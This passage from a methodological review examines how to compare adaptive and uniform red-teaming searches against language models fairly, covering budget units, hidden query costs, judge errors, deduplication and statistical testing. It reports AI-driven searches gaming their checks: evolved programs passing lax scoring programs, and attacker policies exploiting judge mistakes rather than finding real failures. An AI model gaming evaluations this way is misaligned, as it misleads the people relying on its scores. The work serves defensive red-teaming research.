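It is less clear how far the result extends to stronger targets. Results varied widely even among the original five. At 100 calls, perturbation scored 71.0% and the tree search 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, but on GPT-4o perturbation scored 54.5% and the tree search 85.0%. On three newer closed models, with a limit of 20 calls and a different judge, perturbation averaged 7.0% and the tree search 35.0%. The tree search would probably lead at 20 calls on the older targets too, but by much less. All seven searches also used small attacker models, with about 7 billion parameters,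 which may have limited their performance. *GPT-Red* (2026), which used a different attacker, found that sequential querying did better than independent attempts at the same query budget.

### Tokens and proposals in program search

In code evolution, Gideoni and colleagues matched budgets by money, at $20 per problem, but most studies match the number of proposals, meaning candidate programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs of three evolution systems on five tasks to see how changing the budget unit affects the comparison with independent sampling.

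One proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and task, while one independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. The prompt for a proposal contains the program under revision and part of the archive of earlier programs, and both grow during a run. The systems also make extra calls for retries and to guide the search. So when evolution and its control were given the same number of proposals, evolution used roughly six times as many tokens.

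When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of system and task and fell slightly behind on one. On the other three pairs, all from a single geometry task, it won by 23% to 28%. Counting model calls instead of proposals barely helped match the budgets, because later calls are longer than earlier ones.

Switching from equal proposals to equal tokens accounted for little of this correction. The average advantage fell from 8.5% to 6.9%, and the number of pairs within 5% rose from 11 to 12. An audit of the winning programs mattered most. On a task that requires scheduling 300 transactions, one system's best program had scored 5.06 times as high as the best sample. It had scheduled only three transactions, and the scoring program had accepted the result. Matching tokens did not change this ratio, but it fell to 1.02 when Oved and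 colleagues reran the programs and required complete schedules.

Two further findings favor evolution. With a different language model, its average advantage on three of the tasks was 30% at equal tokens. The main comparison ended when the pool of 8,000 samples ran out, at about a fifth of the budget the evolution runs used, and evolution was still improving at that point.

The choice of budget unit had a small effect in program search, but it may matter more in red teaming. Program search scores only the best program found, and the last doubling of the sample pool raised that score by between 0% and 3.6%, so six times as many attempts added very little. In red teaming, every hit counts, so extra attempts keep adding to the total. If a uniform arm hits on 6% of queries and uses a sixth as many tokens per query as the adaptive arm, the adaptive arm needs a hit rate of 36% to match it at equal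 tokens.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined how to divide a budget between more runs and longer ones by calculating the expected best score for every combination of up to 40 runs and 200 iterations per run. With about 800 proposals on a server-scheduling task, one system did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and another with 36 runs of 22, so giving both the same split would handicap at least one of them.

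Rankings also changed with the number of runs. On a data-transfer task, the system that came last with one run came first with forty. However, the token study found that this system's best program for the task had misreported its cost, which weakens this example. On the geometry task, where the scoring program checks its inputs properly, the leader also changed between one run and forty, but the final margin was under 1%. The evidence for different best splits is therefore stronger than the evidence for reversed rankings.

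Splitting the query budget into several runs does not change the expected hits for a uniform arm with independent draws, since ten runs of 100 queries are equivalent to one run of 1,000. For an adaptive arm, the split is a setting that can change the result, because restarting the policy erases what it has learned. Researchers should fix the split before the main comparison and report it.

### Spending outside the count

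An adaptive policy may use queries to warm up, collect training data or go through several rounds of tuning, and the write-up may leave these queries out of the reported count.

In 2023 Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, published an unusually explicit account. Their policy selects test inputs from a pool by fitting a statistical model to earlier results. They listed how often each method called the target and the classifier that scored offensiveness, where N is the query limit and P the size of the pool:

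| Method | Calls to the target | Calls to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, and the basic adaptive policy | N | N |
| Choosing the most offensive-looking inputs, and an adaptive policy that also sees those scores | N | P + N |
| Two generators built from results on the whole pool | P + N | P + N |

The rows show which comparisons are fair. Lee and colleagues compared the basic policy with random sampling, and compared the policy that sees input scores with the baseline that also uses them. In one experiment, with N at 20,000 and P at a million, one of the generators produced failures on 12.0% of its test queries and the basic adaptive policy on 10.3%, but the generator had called the target 51 times as often. Random sampling had a hit rate of 0.8% on this pool, so the generator's million preliminary calls would have exposed about 8,000 failures, more than three times the 2,400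 in its reported result.

Uncounted queries are easy to price. Suppose a policy trains on 2,000 queries whose finds do not count, perhaps because they came from a different target. It then hits on 12% of its queries, and uniform sampling hits on 6%. A fair control may spend the 2,000 queries too, and for the control they all count:

| Test queries after training | Hits, trained policy | Hits, uniform with 2,000 extra queries |
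|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 180 |
| 2,000 | 240 | 240 |
| 4,000 | 480 | 360 |

The policy needs 2,000 test queries after training to match uniform sampling's total hits at equal budget, although its hit rate is twice as high from the first test query. In general, with T training queries and hit rates a for the policy and u for uniform sampling, the policy catches up after T × u/(a − u) test queries. If its hit rate were 7% instead of 12%, it would need 12,000 test queries.

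If finds made during training count, and 6% of training queries also produce finds, the policy is ahead as soon as testing begins. Reusing the policy also lets it break even sooner. If it serves five targets without retraining, training averages only 400 queries per target, and the policy breaks even after 400 test queries on each. A study that relies on reuse has to show that the policy still works on the later targets.

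Collecting prior knowledge also takes attempts. The success rates that guided *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* came from 30 attacks and 50 requests, or 1,500 attempts if each attack ran once per request. On GPT-5.2, the policy that simply followed those rates made about 260 attempts over the 100 test requests. A team that already has such records needs no extra attempts, but one that has to collect them first would make almost six times as many attempts for the records as for the test.

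Tuning is harder to see because papers rarely report it. If researchers try ten settings of an adaptive policy with 500 queries each and report only the best, they have used 5,000 queries for a result reported as using 500. Choosing the best of ten runs also favors lucky runs. Tuning on a separate target and then rerunning the chosen setting removes that bias, but the tuning queries still belong in the write-up.

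Early stopping has the opposite effect, leaving part of the budget unspent, so two arms with the same limit can use very different numbers of calls. In the Llama 3.1 8B comparison above, both arms could use up to 100 calls on each of 200 requests, but stopped at the first success. The tree search averaged 16.2 calls per request and repeated perturbation 27.4, so He and colleagues counted totals of about 3,240 and 5,480 calls. Perturbation succeeded on nine more requests and used 2,240 more calls.

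Reporting ATC alongside ASR@B shows this. When the aim is to find as many failures as possible across a pool, any calls an arm saves should go back into its budget, and the comparison should continue until both arms have used the same total. Both arms also need the same stopping rule. Stopping on success depends on the judge's verdict, so if only one arm does it, the arms differ in more than their choice of test cases.

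### Report the whole budget curve

Since the winner can depend on the budget, a study should plot the discoveries of both arms at every budget from the first query to the last. This needs no extra queries if the log has one line per query with the verdict, attacker calls, tokens, price and time. The same log gives a curve for each resource, which is how Oved and colleagues could switch from proposals to tokens without rerunning anything. Training queries that produced no counted discoveries should appear on the curve as a flat stretch at the start.

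A curve can also show how much budget each arm needs to reach a given result. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) defines Budget@τ as the predicted number of attempts needed to reach a success rate of τ, and estimates it from a small number of attempts. If the curves for an adaptive arm and its control have both been measured, the two budgets can be compared without extrapolation. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's figures, the adaptive policy scored 374.7 after 100 trials, while round-robin took about 300 trials to reach 372.3. The adaptive policy therefore needed about a third as many trials to reach that level. A red team may find this ratio easier to use than a difference in weighted failures.

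The early part of a long run can misrepresent how a policy would perform in a short one. A policy that explores for the first tenth of its budget will explore for 100 queries in a run of 1,000, but for only ten in a run of 100. Judging it at a budget of 100 by the first 100 queries of the long run would therefore make it look worse than it is. Policies whose behavior depends on the total budget need a separate run at each budget of interest, while a single shuffled round-robin run can be scored at any point.

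A curve with many points also gives researchers many chances to find one where the adaptive arm leads. They should name the main resource and the main budget before the first run, and base the headline claim on the result at that budget. If the curves cross, the claim should include the crossing point, because the other arm may work better for readers with a smaller or larger budget.

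## Deciding what counts as a discovery

A budget curve plots discoveries against budget, so the definition of a discovery can determine which arm scores higher. A discovery can be defined in at least five ways.

| Measure | What it counts | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | Every query the judge marks as a failure | Collecting examples, for instance to train a filter, or checking that a failure recurs |
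| Distinct failures | Each failure once | Making a list of things to fix |
| Severity-weighted failures | Failures multiplied by a score for the harm they would do | Deciding what to fix first, or whether to release |
| Category coverage | Categories with at least one failure | Finding out how widely the target fails |
| Time to first failure | Queries up to the first hit | Showing that the target can fail at all |

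*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) defines coverage over categories of a safety policy and, optionally, languages. It points out that high coverage can result from either an effective search or an unsafe target, so coverage can be used to compare two searches only if both are run against the same target. The other four measures have the same limitation.

### Three policies on 100 scenarios

Suppose the search space holds 100 scenarios. Twenty of them fail with probability 0.3 on each query, and the other 80 never fail. Each arm may send 300 queries. A distinct failure is a scenario that has failed at least once.

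Round-robin sends three queries to each scenario, so the expected number of hits is 20 × 3 × 0.3 = 18. A scenario that can fail does so at least once in three queries with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, so the expected number of distinct failures is 20 × 0.657 = 13.1.

A "repeater" cycles through the scenarios until its first hit, then sends every remaining query to that scenario. Each early query has about a 6% chance of a hit (0.2 × 0.3), so the first hit takes 16 or 17 queries on average. The remaining 284 or so produce about 85 more hits, for a total of about 86, all of them the same distinct failure.

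A "retirer" also cycles through the scenarios, but drops each one after its first failure. Its first cycle takes 100 queries and finds 6 failures. The second takes 94 and finds 14 × 0.3 = 4.2, and the third takes 89.8 and finds 9.8 × 0.3 = 2.9. The remaining 16 or so queries begin a fourth cycle and find 0.4 more, for a total of 13.5.

The table adds two assumptions. The scenarios fall into ten categories with two failing scenarios each, and five of the failing scenarios have a severity of 5 and the other fifteen have a severity of 1.

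| | Round-robin | Repeater | Retirer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 18 | 86 | 13.5 |
| Severity-weighted hits | 36 | 172 | 27 |
| Distinct failures | 13.1 | 1 | 13.5 |
| Categories with a failure | 8.8 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Queries to first hit | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The repeater gets almost five times as many hits as round-robin, but round-robin leads 13 to 1 on distinct failures. Someone could use the same log to argue that adaptation works or that it doesn't, depending on which measure they chose. The severity-weighted average also obscures variation between runs. The repeater scores about 430 in a quarter of its runs and 86 in the rest, depending on which scenario fails first.

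The retirer uses feedback sensibly but gains only 0.4 distinct failures. Retiring scenarios frees just 16 queries, and the 80 harmless scenarios still use most of the budget. The retirer can't drop them because its feedback doesn't distinguish a scenario that never fails from one that hasn't failed yet.

Time to first failure is the same for all three policies because neither adaptive policy changes its behavior before it finds a failure. If similar scenarios tend to fail together, a policy could learn from passes, for instance by leaving a category after ten passes in a row. Otherwise, a faster first failure is a sign of prior knowledge or luck.

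### How often real searches repeat themselves

The repeater is exaggerated, but real searches can come close to it, even without feedback. In *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used an existing random program generator to test three compilers for machine-learning models, with 10,000 programs each. The run with the most crash reports found the fewest distinct defects, with 276 reports from 2 defects. The other two runs produced 127 reports from 4 defects and 49 reports from 3.

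Feng and colleagues summarise this concentration with an "effective number" of defects, B²/Σb², where B is the total number of reports and b is the number caused by each defect. This is the number of equally common defects that would produce the same concentration. In the run with 276 reports, one defect caused 272 and another caused 4, so the effective number is 1.03. A red-teaming study could calculate this for each arm from that arm's ordinary log.

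Their own tool uses past results to avoid repeats. Once someone has described the conditions that trigger a known defect, the generator steers away from them. On one compiler, this cut crash reports from 254 to 25 over 10,000 programs. Measured by hits, that is a tenfold loss, even though the tool is meant to reduce repeats. The comparison had one run per configuration and covered only the defects that had been described, so it shows that the tool suppresses repeats, not that it finds more new defects. Measuring variety in the test cases is not a substitute for counting defects either, because very different programs can trigger the same faulty code.

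### Impact-weighted failures in the airline study

The airline study by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury is the clearest published case of an adaptive policy beating round-robin on a severity-weighted measure. They replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios by shuffling each scenario's trials and revealing the next one whenever a policy chose that scenario. They used the same 30 sets of shuffles for every policy.

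Thompson sampling keeps a Beta(a, b) distribution for each scenario's failure rate, where a is one plus the number of failures and b is one plus the number of passes. An untried scenario has Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. One failure raises the mean to 0.67, and three failures in three trials raise it to 0.8. Because the policy ranks scenarios by random draws from these distributions, an untried scenario sometimes outranks one that has already failed. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the policy explores less.

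The full version, contextual Thompson sampling, also learns across scenarios. After every trial it fits a logistic regression that predicts failure from features such as whether the task involves a payment or a change of date. It then adds the prediction p to each scenario's record as if it were two extra trials:

a = 1 + 2p + failures

b = 1 + 2(1 − p) + passes

An untried scenario with a predicted failure rate of 0.8 starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4), which has a mean of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Using predictions this way raised the score by 10.9 at 50 trials and 9.7 at 100, but had no detectable effect at larger budgets.

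At 50 trials, contextual Thompson sampling recovered 86.1% of the attainable impact-weighted failures, compared with 24.9% for round-robin. The attainable score is 250, the total from picking, with hindsight, 50 recorded failures that each have the maximum impact of 5. Much of the difference comes from the 24 scenarios that never failed, which took up 34.2% of round-robin's budget but only 2.8% of contextual Thompson sampling's.

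Maji and Ghose Chowdhury weight failures by consequence because a failed lookup matters much less than a failed payment that nobody can reverse, while uniform testing treats the two alike. This is a good reason, especially for a team that retests an agent after every change and can run only a few dozen trials. But their objective sums impact × failure over all trials, so it counts a scenario's full impact every time it fails. The tenth failure of one booking scenario adds as much to the total as the first failure of another with the same impact.

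Multiplying the paper's figures for cost and for failures per dollar gives about 22 failures in 50 trials for round-robin and 44 for contextual Thompson sampling. The 3.5-fold advantage therefore comes from twice as many failures and a 1.7-fold rise in average impact, from 2.9 to 4.9.

Round-robin had not repeated any scenario by trial 50, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios. The paper does not report how many distinct scenarios failed under the adaptive arms. For the contextual policy, the number could be anywhere from 3 (no scenario has more than 17 recorded trials) to 44. The number is easier to estimate for the arm that follows observed failure rates and ignores impact. That arm had about 42 failures and spent 5.5% of its budget, or 2.75 trials, on scenarios that never fail, which make up 34% of the corpus. If the order in which it tried new scenarios was unrelated to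 whether they fail, it tried at most about eight, of which about five could fail. Its 42 failures would then come from about five scenarios, compared with 22 for round-robin.

That guess does not apply to the contextual policy, which is guided by impact and features from the start. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that more failures need not mean more diverse ones. They released the recorded trials, so anyone could count the distinct failing scenarios without sending new queries.

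The impact scores are prior knowledge, but the study has no informed arm that ranks scenarios by impact and ignores results. Even its "static" risk-aware arm uses results, because it multiplies impact by the observed failure rate. If the scenarios with an impact of 5 fail as often as the average scenario, about 43% of the time, an arm that cycled through only those scenarios would score 50 × 0.43 × 5, or about 108. That would account for 46 of the 153 points by which contextual Thompson sampling beat round-robin. The real share could be much higher or lower, since severe scenarios may have a different failure rate.

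### Failures per token and failing tasks

Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) report hits and coverage separately in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*. They test customer-service agents on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with a language model playing the customer. Their method saves the state of a conversation, returns to a turn where a different customer message might change the agent's behavior, and continues from there rather than starting every conversation from the beginning.

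One of their measures is the number of failed conversations per 100,000 tokens that the agent generates, which counts repeats. The other is the number of tasks with at least one failure. They added the parts of the method one at a time, with 12 conversations per task throughout:

| Version | Failures per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full conversations and 4 branches | 15.1 | 75 |
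| The same, with customer messages written to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, using the least similar of three such messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching alone uses fewer tokens per failure than running full conversations, but it finds failures in fewer tasks. A branch saves tokens by reusing the opening turns, which also limits it to continuing conversations that have already begun in a particular way. The full method does best on both measures, although it leads by only three failing tasks.

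Nakash and colleagues also plot the number of failing tasks against total tokens, which is more useful for a team that wants a list of weak spots. On the airline tasks, going from four full conversations per task to six used nearly 400,000 extra tokens and left the number of failing tasks at 40. Adding two branches to the four conversations used 270,000 extra tokens and raised the number to 42. Counting failing tasks is still a coarse measure, because an agent can fail the same task in two unrelated ways.

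### When the judge is wrong

All of these measures rely on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing, which rules out comparing hits in one arm with distinct failures in the other. The second, measurement validity, requires that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately.

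A judge's errors threaten the second condition. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate is:

E[ASR] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. The same can happen when two search policies are run against one target, because different prompts draw out different kinds of response. Using the same judge for both policies is therefore necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient.

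A false discovery can also come from a test prompt that isn't actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published benchmark and found that compliance would clearly violate the provider's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. An adaptive method that favors successful prompts will drift toward prompts like these, because there is no reason for a target model to refuse them.

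Even a small error rate matters when real failures are rare. Suppose the judge in the 100-scenario example catches every failure but also flags 2% of harmless responses at random. Round-robin then collects 282 × 0.02 = 5.6 false hits along with its 18 real ones. Its list of distinct failures gains 80 × (1 − 0.98³) = 4.7 scenarios that never fail, about a quarter of the list.

Querying the same scenario repeatedly averages out the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. Suppose the judge always flags the target's harmless response to one scenario. Round-robin queries that scenario three times and records three false hits and one false distinct failure. A policy that seeks the highest observed failure rate may use most of its remaining budget on this scenario once it finds it, because the observed rate there is 100%, compared with 30% in scenarios with real failures. It would then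 be exploiting the judge's error rather than finding failures in the target.

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behavior, Mikayel Samvelyan describes an evolutionary search for diverse attack prompts. The search selected prompts by the probability a classifier assigned to the response being unsafe. It found prompts that confused both the classifier and the target, so its archive filled up with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compares responses with one another, which was harder to fool.

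In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a bank's system, where an attacker model learns from a judge's scores. They picked out 274 credited successes in which the judge's explanation suggested that the target had misbehaved in a way other than the one intended. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 and confirmed that none had met its goal. Because the team selected these cases for looking suspicious, the overall error rate can't be estimated from them. But Liu and colleagues note that a goal that earns false credit may come up again, which would multiply the mistake.

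Judge errors can also inflate the uniform arm's success rate if it makes many attempts per request and needs only one success. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts produce at least one false success for 39% of requests that the target always refuses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence of this from 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By its counts, human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The text attaches the percentages to the wrong counts, but the spread of ratings it describes fits the 22%.) In one comparison, repeated random perturbation had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful.

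That correction is somewhat harsh, because an attack with several flagged responses to a request succeeds if any one of them is real. If each has a 22% chance of being real and the errors are independent, at least one of five flagged responses is real 71% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar material. Even so, *A Coin Flip for Safety* sensibly recommends collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first.

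The study also tested four other judges on a balanced sample of these responses and found them only slightly better than chance. Judges would do better on a full log, because most of it is obvious refusals. But accuracy matters most on the flagged responses, because those are the ones that count as discoveries.

### When the clustering is wrong

Counting distinct failures is easy if the unit is a scenario or a task. It is harder if a language model writes new prompts throughout the search, because someone has to decide which failures are the same. The usual method turns each failure into a vector and groups those whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. A threshold set too high splits one failure into several, and one set too low merges different failures.

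The choice of what counts as a discovery can change the result a good deal. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026) used up to 32 simulated users with different personalities to look for problems in a chatbot. With all 32, there was a 75% gap between the raw and deduplicated counts. The number of unique findings grew as a power of the number of users, with an exponent between 0.62 and 0.76 for deduplication thresholds from 0.60 to 0.70. Going from one user to 32 therefore multiplied the unique findings by 8.6 to 13.9, depending on the threshold.

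Splitting one failure into several clusters favors the arm with more hits. *GPTrace* (2025), a tool that groups software crashes by cause, mostly puts the crashes from one bug into one large cluster, and any extra clusters tend to hold a few stray duplicates. If 5% of the repeater's 86 hits strayed this way and each formed its own cluster, its single distinct failure would be counted as about five. Splitting would also favor an arm whose generator varies the wording more, even if the target fails the same way each time.

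*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) shows how to report this by counting clusters of failures for seven testing methods at three thresholds. As the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the count for the leading method rises from 11,659 to 12,638, and the count for the best of the five older methods rises from 5,910 to 6,590. The counts change by about a tenth, but all seven methods keep their rank. If the ranking had changed, the results would not have safely supported a claim about which method found more.

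When there are few enough failures to review by hand, people should group them by cause. Feng and colleagues had one researcher assign each compiler crash report to a defect and another check the assignments. Red teams will find this harder, because a language model's failure has no stack trace showing the cause.

### Scoring both arms

The judge that guides the adaptive policy should not also decide whether that policy beat uniform sampling. A separate judge can score the complete logs of both arms after the search. It should be a different model with its own instructions, and the policy should never receive its verdicts. This removes many of the first judge's mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit. When Liu and colleagues gave their 274 false successes to a different model, it rejected 223 of them, or 81%.

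The other 51 are a reason to have people check as well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agree almost unanimously and are still wrong, so adding more automated judges won't necessarily help. For a blind audit, the researchers pool the finds from both arms, remove anything that shows which arm produced them, shuffle them, and have people decide which are real. Auditors should see the original request and the response but not the attack prompt, because its style could reveal the arm.

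Suppose the scoring judge flags 60 distinct failures in the adaptive arm and 40 in the uniform arm. If auditors confirm half of the first set and 80% of the second, the totals become 30 and 32, which erases the adaptive arm's lead. Auditors can read all 100 flagged failures in a study this small. In a larger study they can read a random sample from each arm, and the write-up should give the confirmed share for each. They should also read some unflagged responses, since a judge that misses more failures in one arm also distorts the comparison.

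Researchers should deduplicate the finds after the audit, and should also pool both arms before doing so. If they cluster each arm separately, the same failure can count as one discovery in one arm and three in the other. Pooled clustering also shows how many failures both arms found and how many only one arm found, which may interest a red team more than the difference between the totals.

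## Replicating the runs and testing the difference

Scoring gives each arm a total, which would change if the whole study were repeated. To judge whether a gap between the arms is more than luck, researchers need to know how much each total varies between repeats.

### The run as the unit of replication

Queries in an adaptive run aren't independent, because each one depends on the results before it. Suppose a target has two weaknesses, one that produces hits on 20% of the queries aimed at it and one that produces hits on 4%. An adaptive policy spends nearly all of its 500 queries on whichever it finds first. If each is equally likely to come first, half of the runs end with about 100 hits and half with about 20, for an average of 60. A researcher who does a single run and treats its 500 queries as independent will report a 95% interval of about 82 to 118 hits in the first case and 11 to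 29 in the second. Neither interval contains 60, so intervals computed this way almost always miss the policy's average, though they should contain it 95% of the time.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a network simulation that records a million packet delays in one run, which is one experimental unit observed a million times. Researchers can avoid the mistake by reducing each independent run to one number and calculating every average, interval and test from those numbers. In red teaming, that number is the count of discoveries in the run at the main budget. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) warns of the same mistake in agent evaluations that run four models on three tasks and report 12 observations, although the four runs of each task have much in common.

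Each run has to start from scratch, with a new seed and an empty memory. If all the runs reuse one trained policy, their spread doesn't show how much retraining would change the results. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports a similar limit in its own results. Its adaptive search used one fixed base seed, so its published ranges don't describe variation across search seeds.

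Results can vary with the test items as well as between search runs. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) accounts for both with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating a study by resampling its data with replacement. Each of the 10,000 rounds resamples whole search branches, each with its own best attack, and the 60 items per task used to score those attacks.

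The uniform arm is easier to replicate. If its queries are drawn independently, researchers can cut one log of 15,000 queries into 30 runs of 500. The adaptive arm needs separate runs, and usually more of them, because its results vary more. For a fixed total number of runs, the estimated difference between the arms is most precise when the number of runs in each arm is proportional to that arm's standard deviation.

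Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 runs and calls 30 comfortable. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, also recommends at least 10, and many more when the tools perform similarly. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) found that 17 of 32 fuzzing papers didn't mention the number of trials. In one of its own comparisons, the difference between two fuzzers was still not significant after thirty 24-hour trials.

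### Five seeds of Go-Explore

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, show how misleading one seed can be. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. The target was a tool-using agent built on GPT-4o-mini. They compared two rules for deciding whether a situation is new. One looks only at the names of the tools the agent has called, and the other also looks at the tools' inputs and outputs and the user's messages. Each rule had five runs of 90 seconds, with these numbers of findings:

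| Seed | Tool names only | Full detail | Conclusion from this seed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 | Full detail finds eight times as many |
| 123 | 0 | 0 | Neither finds anything |
| 456 | 1 | 1 | The rules are equally good |
| 789 | 3 | 4 | Full detail is slightly better |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 | Tool names are slightly better |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 | |

The average difference is 2.8 findings, with a 95% interval of about −5.0 to 10.6 from the five paired differences. Without seed 42, the average difference is exactly zero. The median is 2 for both rules.

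Bhatt and colleagues found that the average seemed to settle after three or four seeds, but they caution that they looked at only one ordering. The running average for full detail is 16, 8, 5.7, 5.3 and 4.6 in the order of the table, and 2, 3, 2.3, 1.8 and 4.6 in reverse. Someone who added the seeds in reverse and stopped after four would have thought the average had settled below 2.

Most of the study's other experiments used only seed 42. One of its main results is that reward bonuses reduced the number of findings from 16 to 1. In the signature comparison, the full-detail rule produced between 0 and 4 findings with every other seed, so 1 is an ordinary result and much of the 94% drop may come from an unusually lucky baseline. The bonuses may still have had an effect, since the agent's tool calls also fell from 84 to 7, but one seed isn't enough to estimate its size.

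Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of findings across their experiments are false positives, so their results are evidence about the noise between runs. They are not evidence about the value of feedback, because both rules are adaptive.

### What 500 queries can show

Even when queries are independent, rare failures take many queries to compare. Suppose the adaptive arm finds 30 failures in 500 queries and the uniform arm finds 25. The rates are 6% and 5%, and the standard error of the difference is

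√(0.06 × 0.94/500 + 0.05 × 0.95/500) = 0.0144

The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval of 1 ± 1.96 × 1.44, or about −1.8 to 3.8 points. The result is inconclusive because this interval is consistent with the adaptive arm finding anywhere from 9 fewer to 19 more failures than uniform sampling in 500 queries.

Researchers can work out the necessary number of queries before they start. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real, each arm needs about

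n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| True failure rates | Queries per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 |

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) approximates the smallest effect that a finished study had an 80% chance of detecting as 2.8 standard errors. With 500 queries per arm, that is about 4 percentage points, so the adaptive arm would have had to find nearly twice as many failures as the uniform arm for the study to have that chance of detecting the difference.

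For an adaptive arm, the same calculation should use runs as the unit. If σ_a and σ_u are the standard deviations between runs and d is the difference in discoveries that matters, each arm needs about 7.85 × (σ_a² + σ_u²)/d² runs. With the spread in the Go-Explore study, detecting a true difference of 2.8 findings would take about 45 seeds per rule, nine times as many as the study had. Longer runs can't replace more runs, because a run of 5,000 queries measures performance at a different budget.

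The choice of test also matters when counts are small. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) ran fuzzers for about 733,000 processor-hours in total. It reported that most fuzzers found few bugs or none, and that outliers made both the mean and the median poor summaries. It therefore used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, and gave the chance that a random run of one fuzzer beats a random run of another, counting a tie as half a win.

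In the Go-Explore data, the chance of winning is 58% for full detail over tool names, which is close to even, although the mean is 2.6 times as high. A high average from rare lucky runs may still be useful to a red team that can do many runs, but a team with one run should care more about the chance of winning. The discovery advantage is a difference in averages, so its test should compare averages, for instance with a bootstrap over runs or a permutation test, which shuffles the arm labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large. The chance of winning can be reported alongside it without any additional runs.

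### Why "not significant" isn't "no advantage"

A small enough study will find no significant difference between any two policies. For this reason, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) commits in its registered plan not to "interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

Before researchers can claim that an advantage is negligible, they must decide how large an advantage would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this the smallest effect size of interest and says that researchers should justify it before seeing the data. For a red team, it might be the number of extra failures that would make the adaptive policy worth building and running.

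An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out differences of that size in both directions. The usual version runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. A non-superiority test checks only that the interval's upper end is below the margin. It usually suits red teaming better, since a team deciding whether to build an adaptive policy doesn't need to know how much worse than uniform sampling the policy might be.

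With a margin of 2.5 points and independent queries, four possible results read as follows:

| Failures, adaptive and uniform | Queries per arm | 95% interval (points) | 90% interval (points) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 25 | 500 | −1.8 to 3.8 | −1.4 to 3.4 | Inconclusive |
| 250 and 250 | 5,000 | −0.9 to 0.9 | −0.7 to 0.7 | No advantage as large as 2.5 |
| 300 and 250 | 5,000 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.3 to 1.7 | A real advantage, but smaller than 2.5 |
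| 450 and 250 | 5,000 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 3.2 to 4.8 | An advantage larger than 2.5 |

The first and third rows have identical failure rates. The third result is statistically significant but too small to matter by the team's own standard, so significance alone doesn't justify the adaptive policy.

If both arms really fail on 5% of queries, a non-superiority test with this margin needs about 940 queries per arm for 80% power, and an equivalence test needs about 1,300.

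Researchers who didn't set a margin in advance can still report what their data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls these figures "exclusion bounds" and says they don't amount to declaring equivalence. If researchers take the margin from their own interval, the result will always pass the equivalence test. One of the paper's bounds, ±0.427, was so wide that the paper labelled the result inconclusive rather than null.

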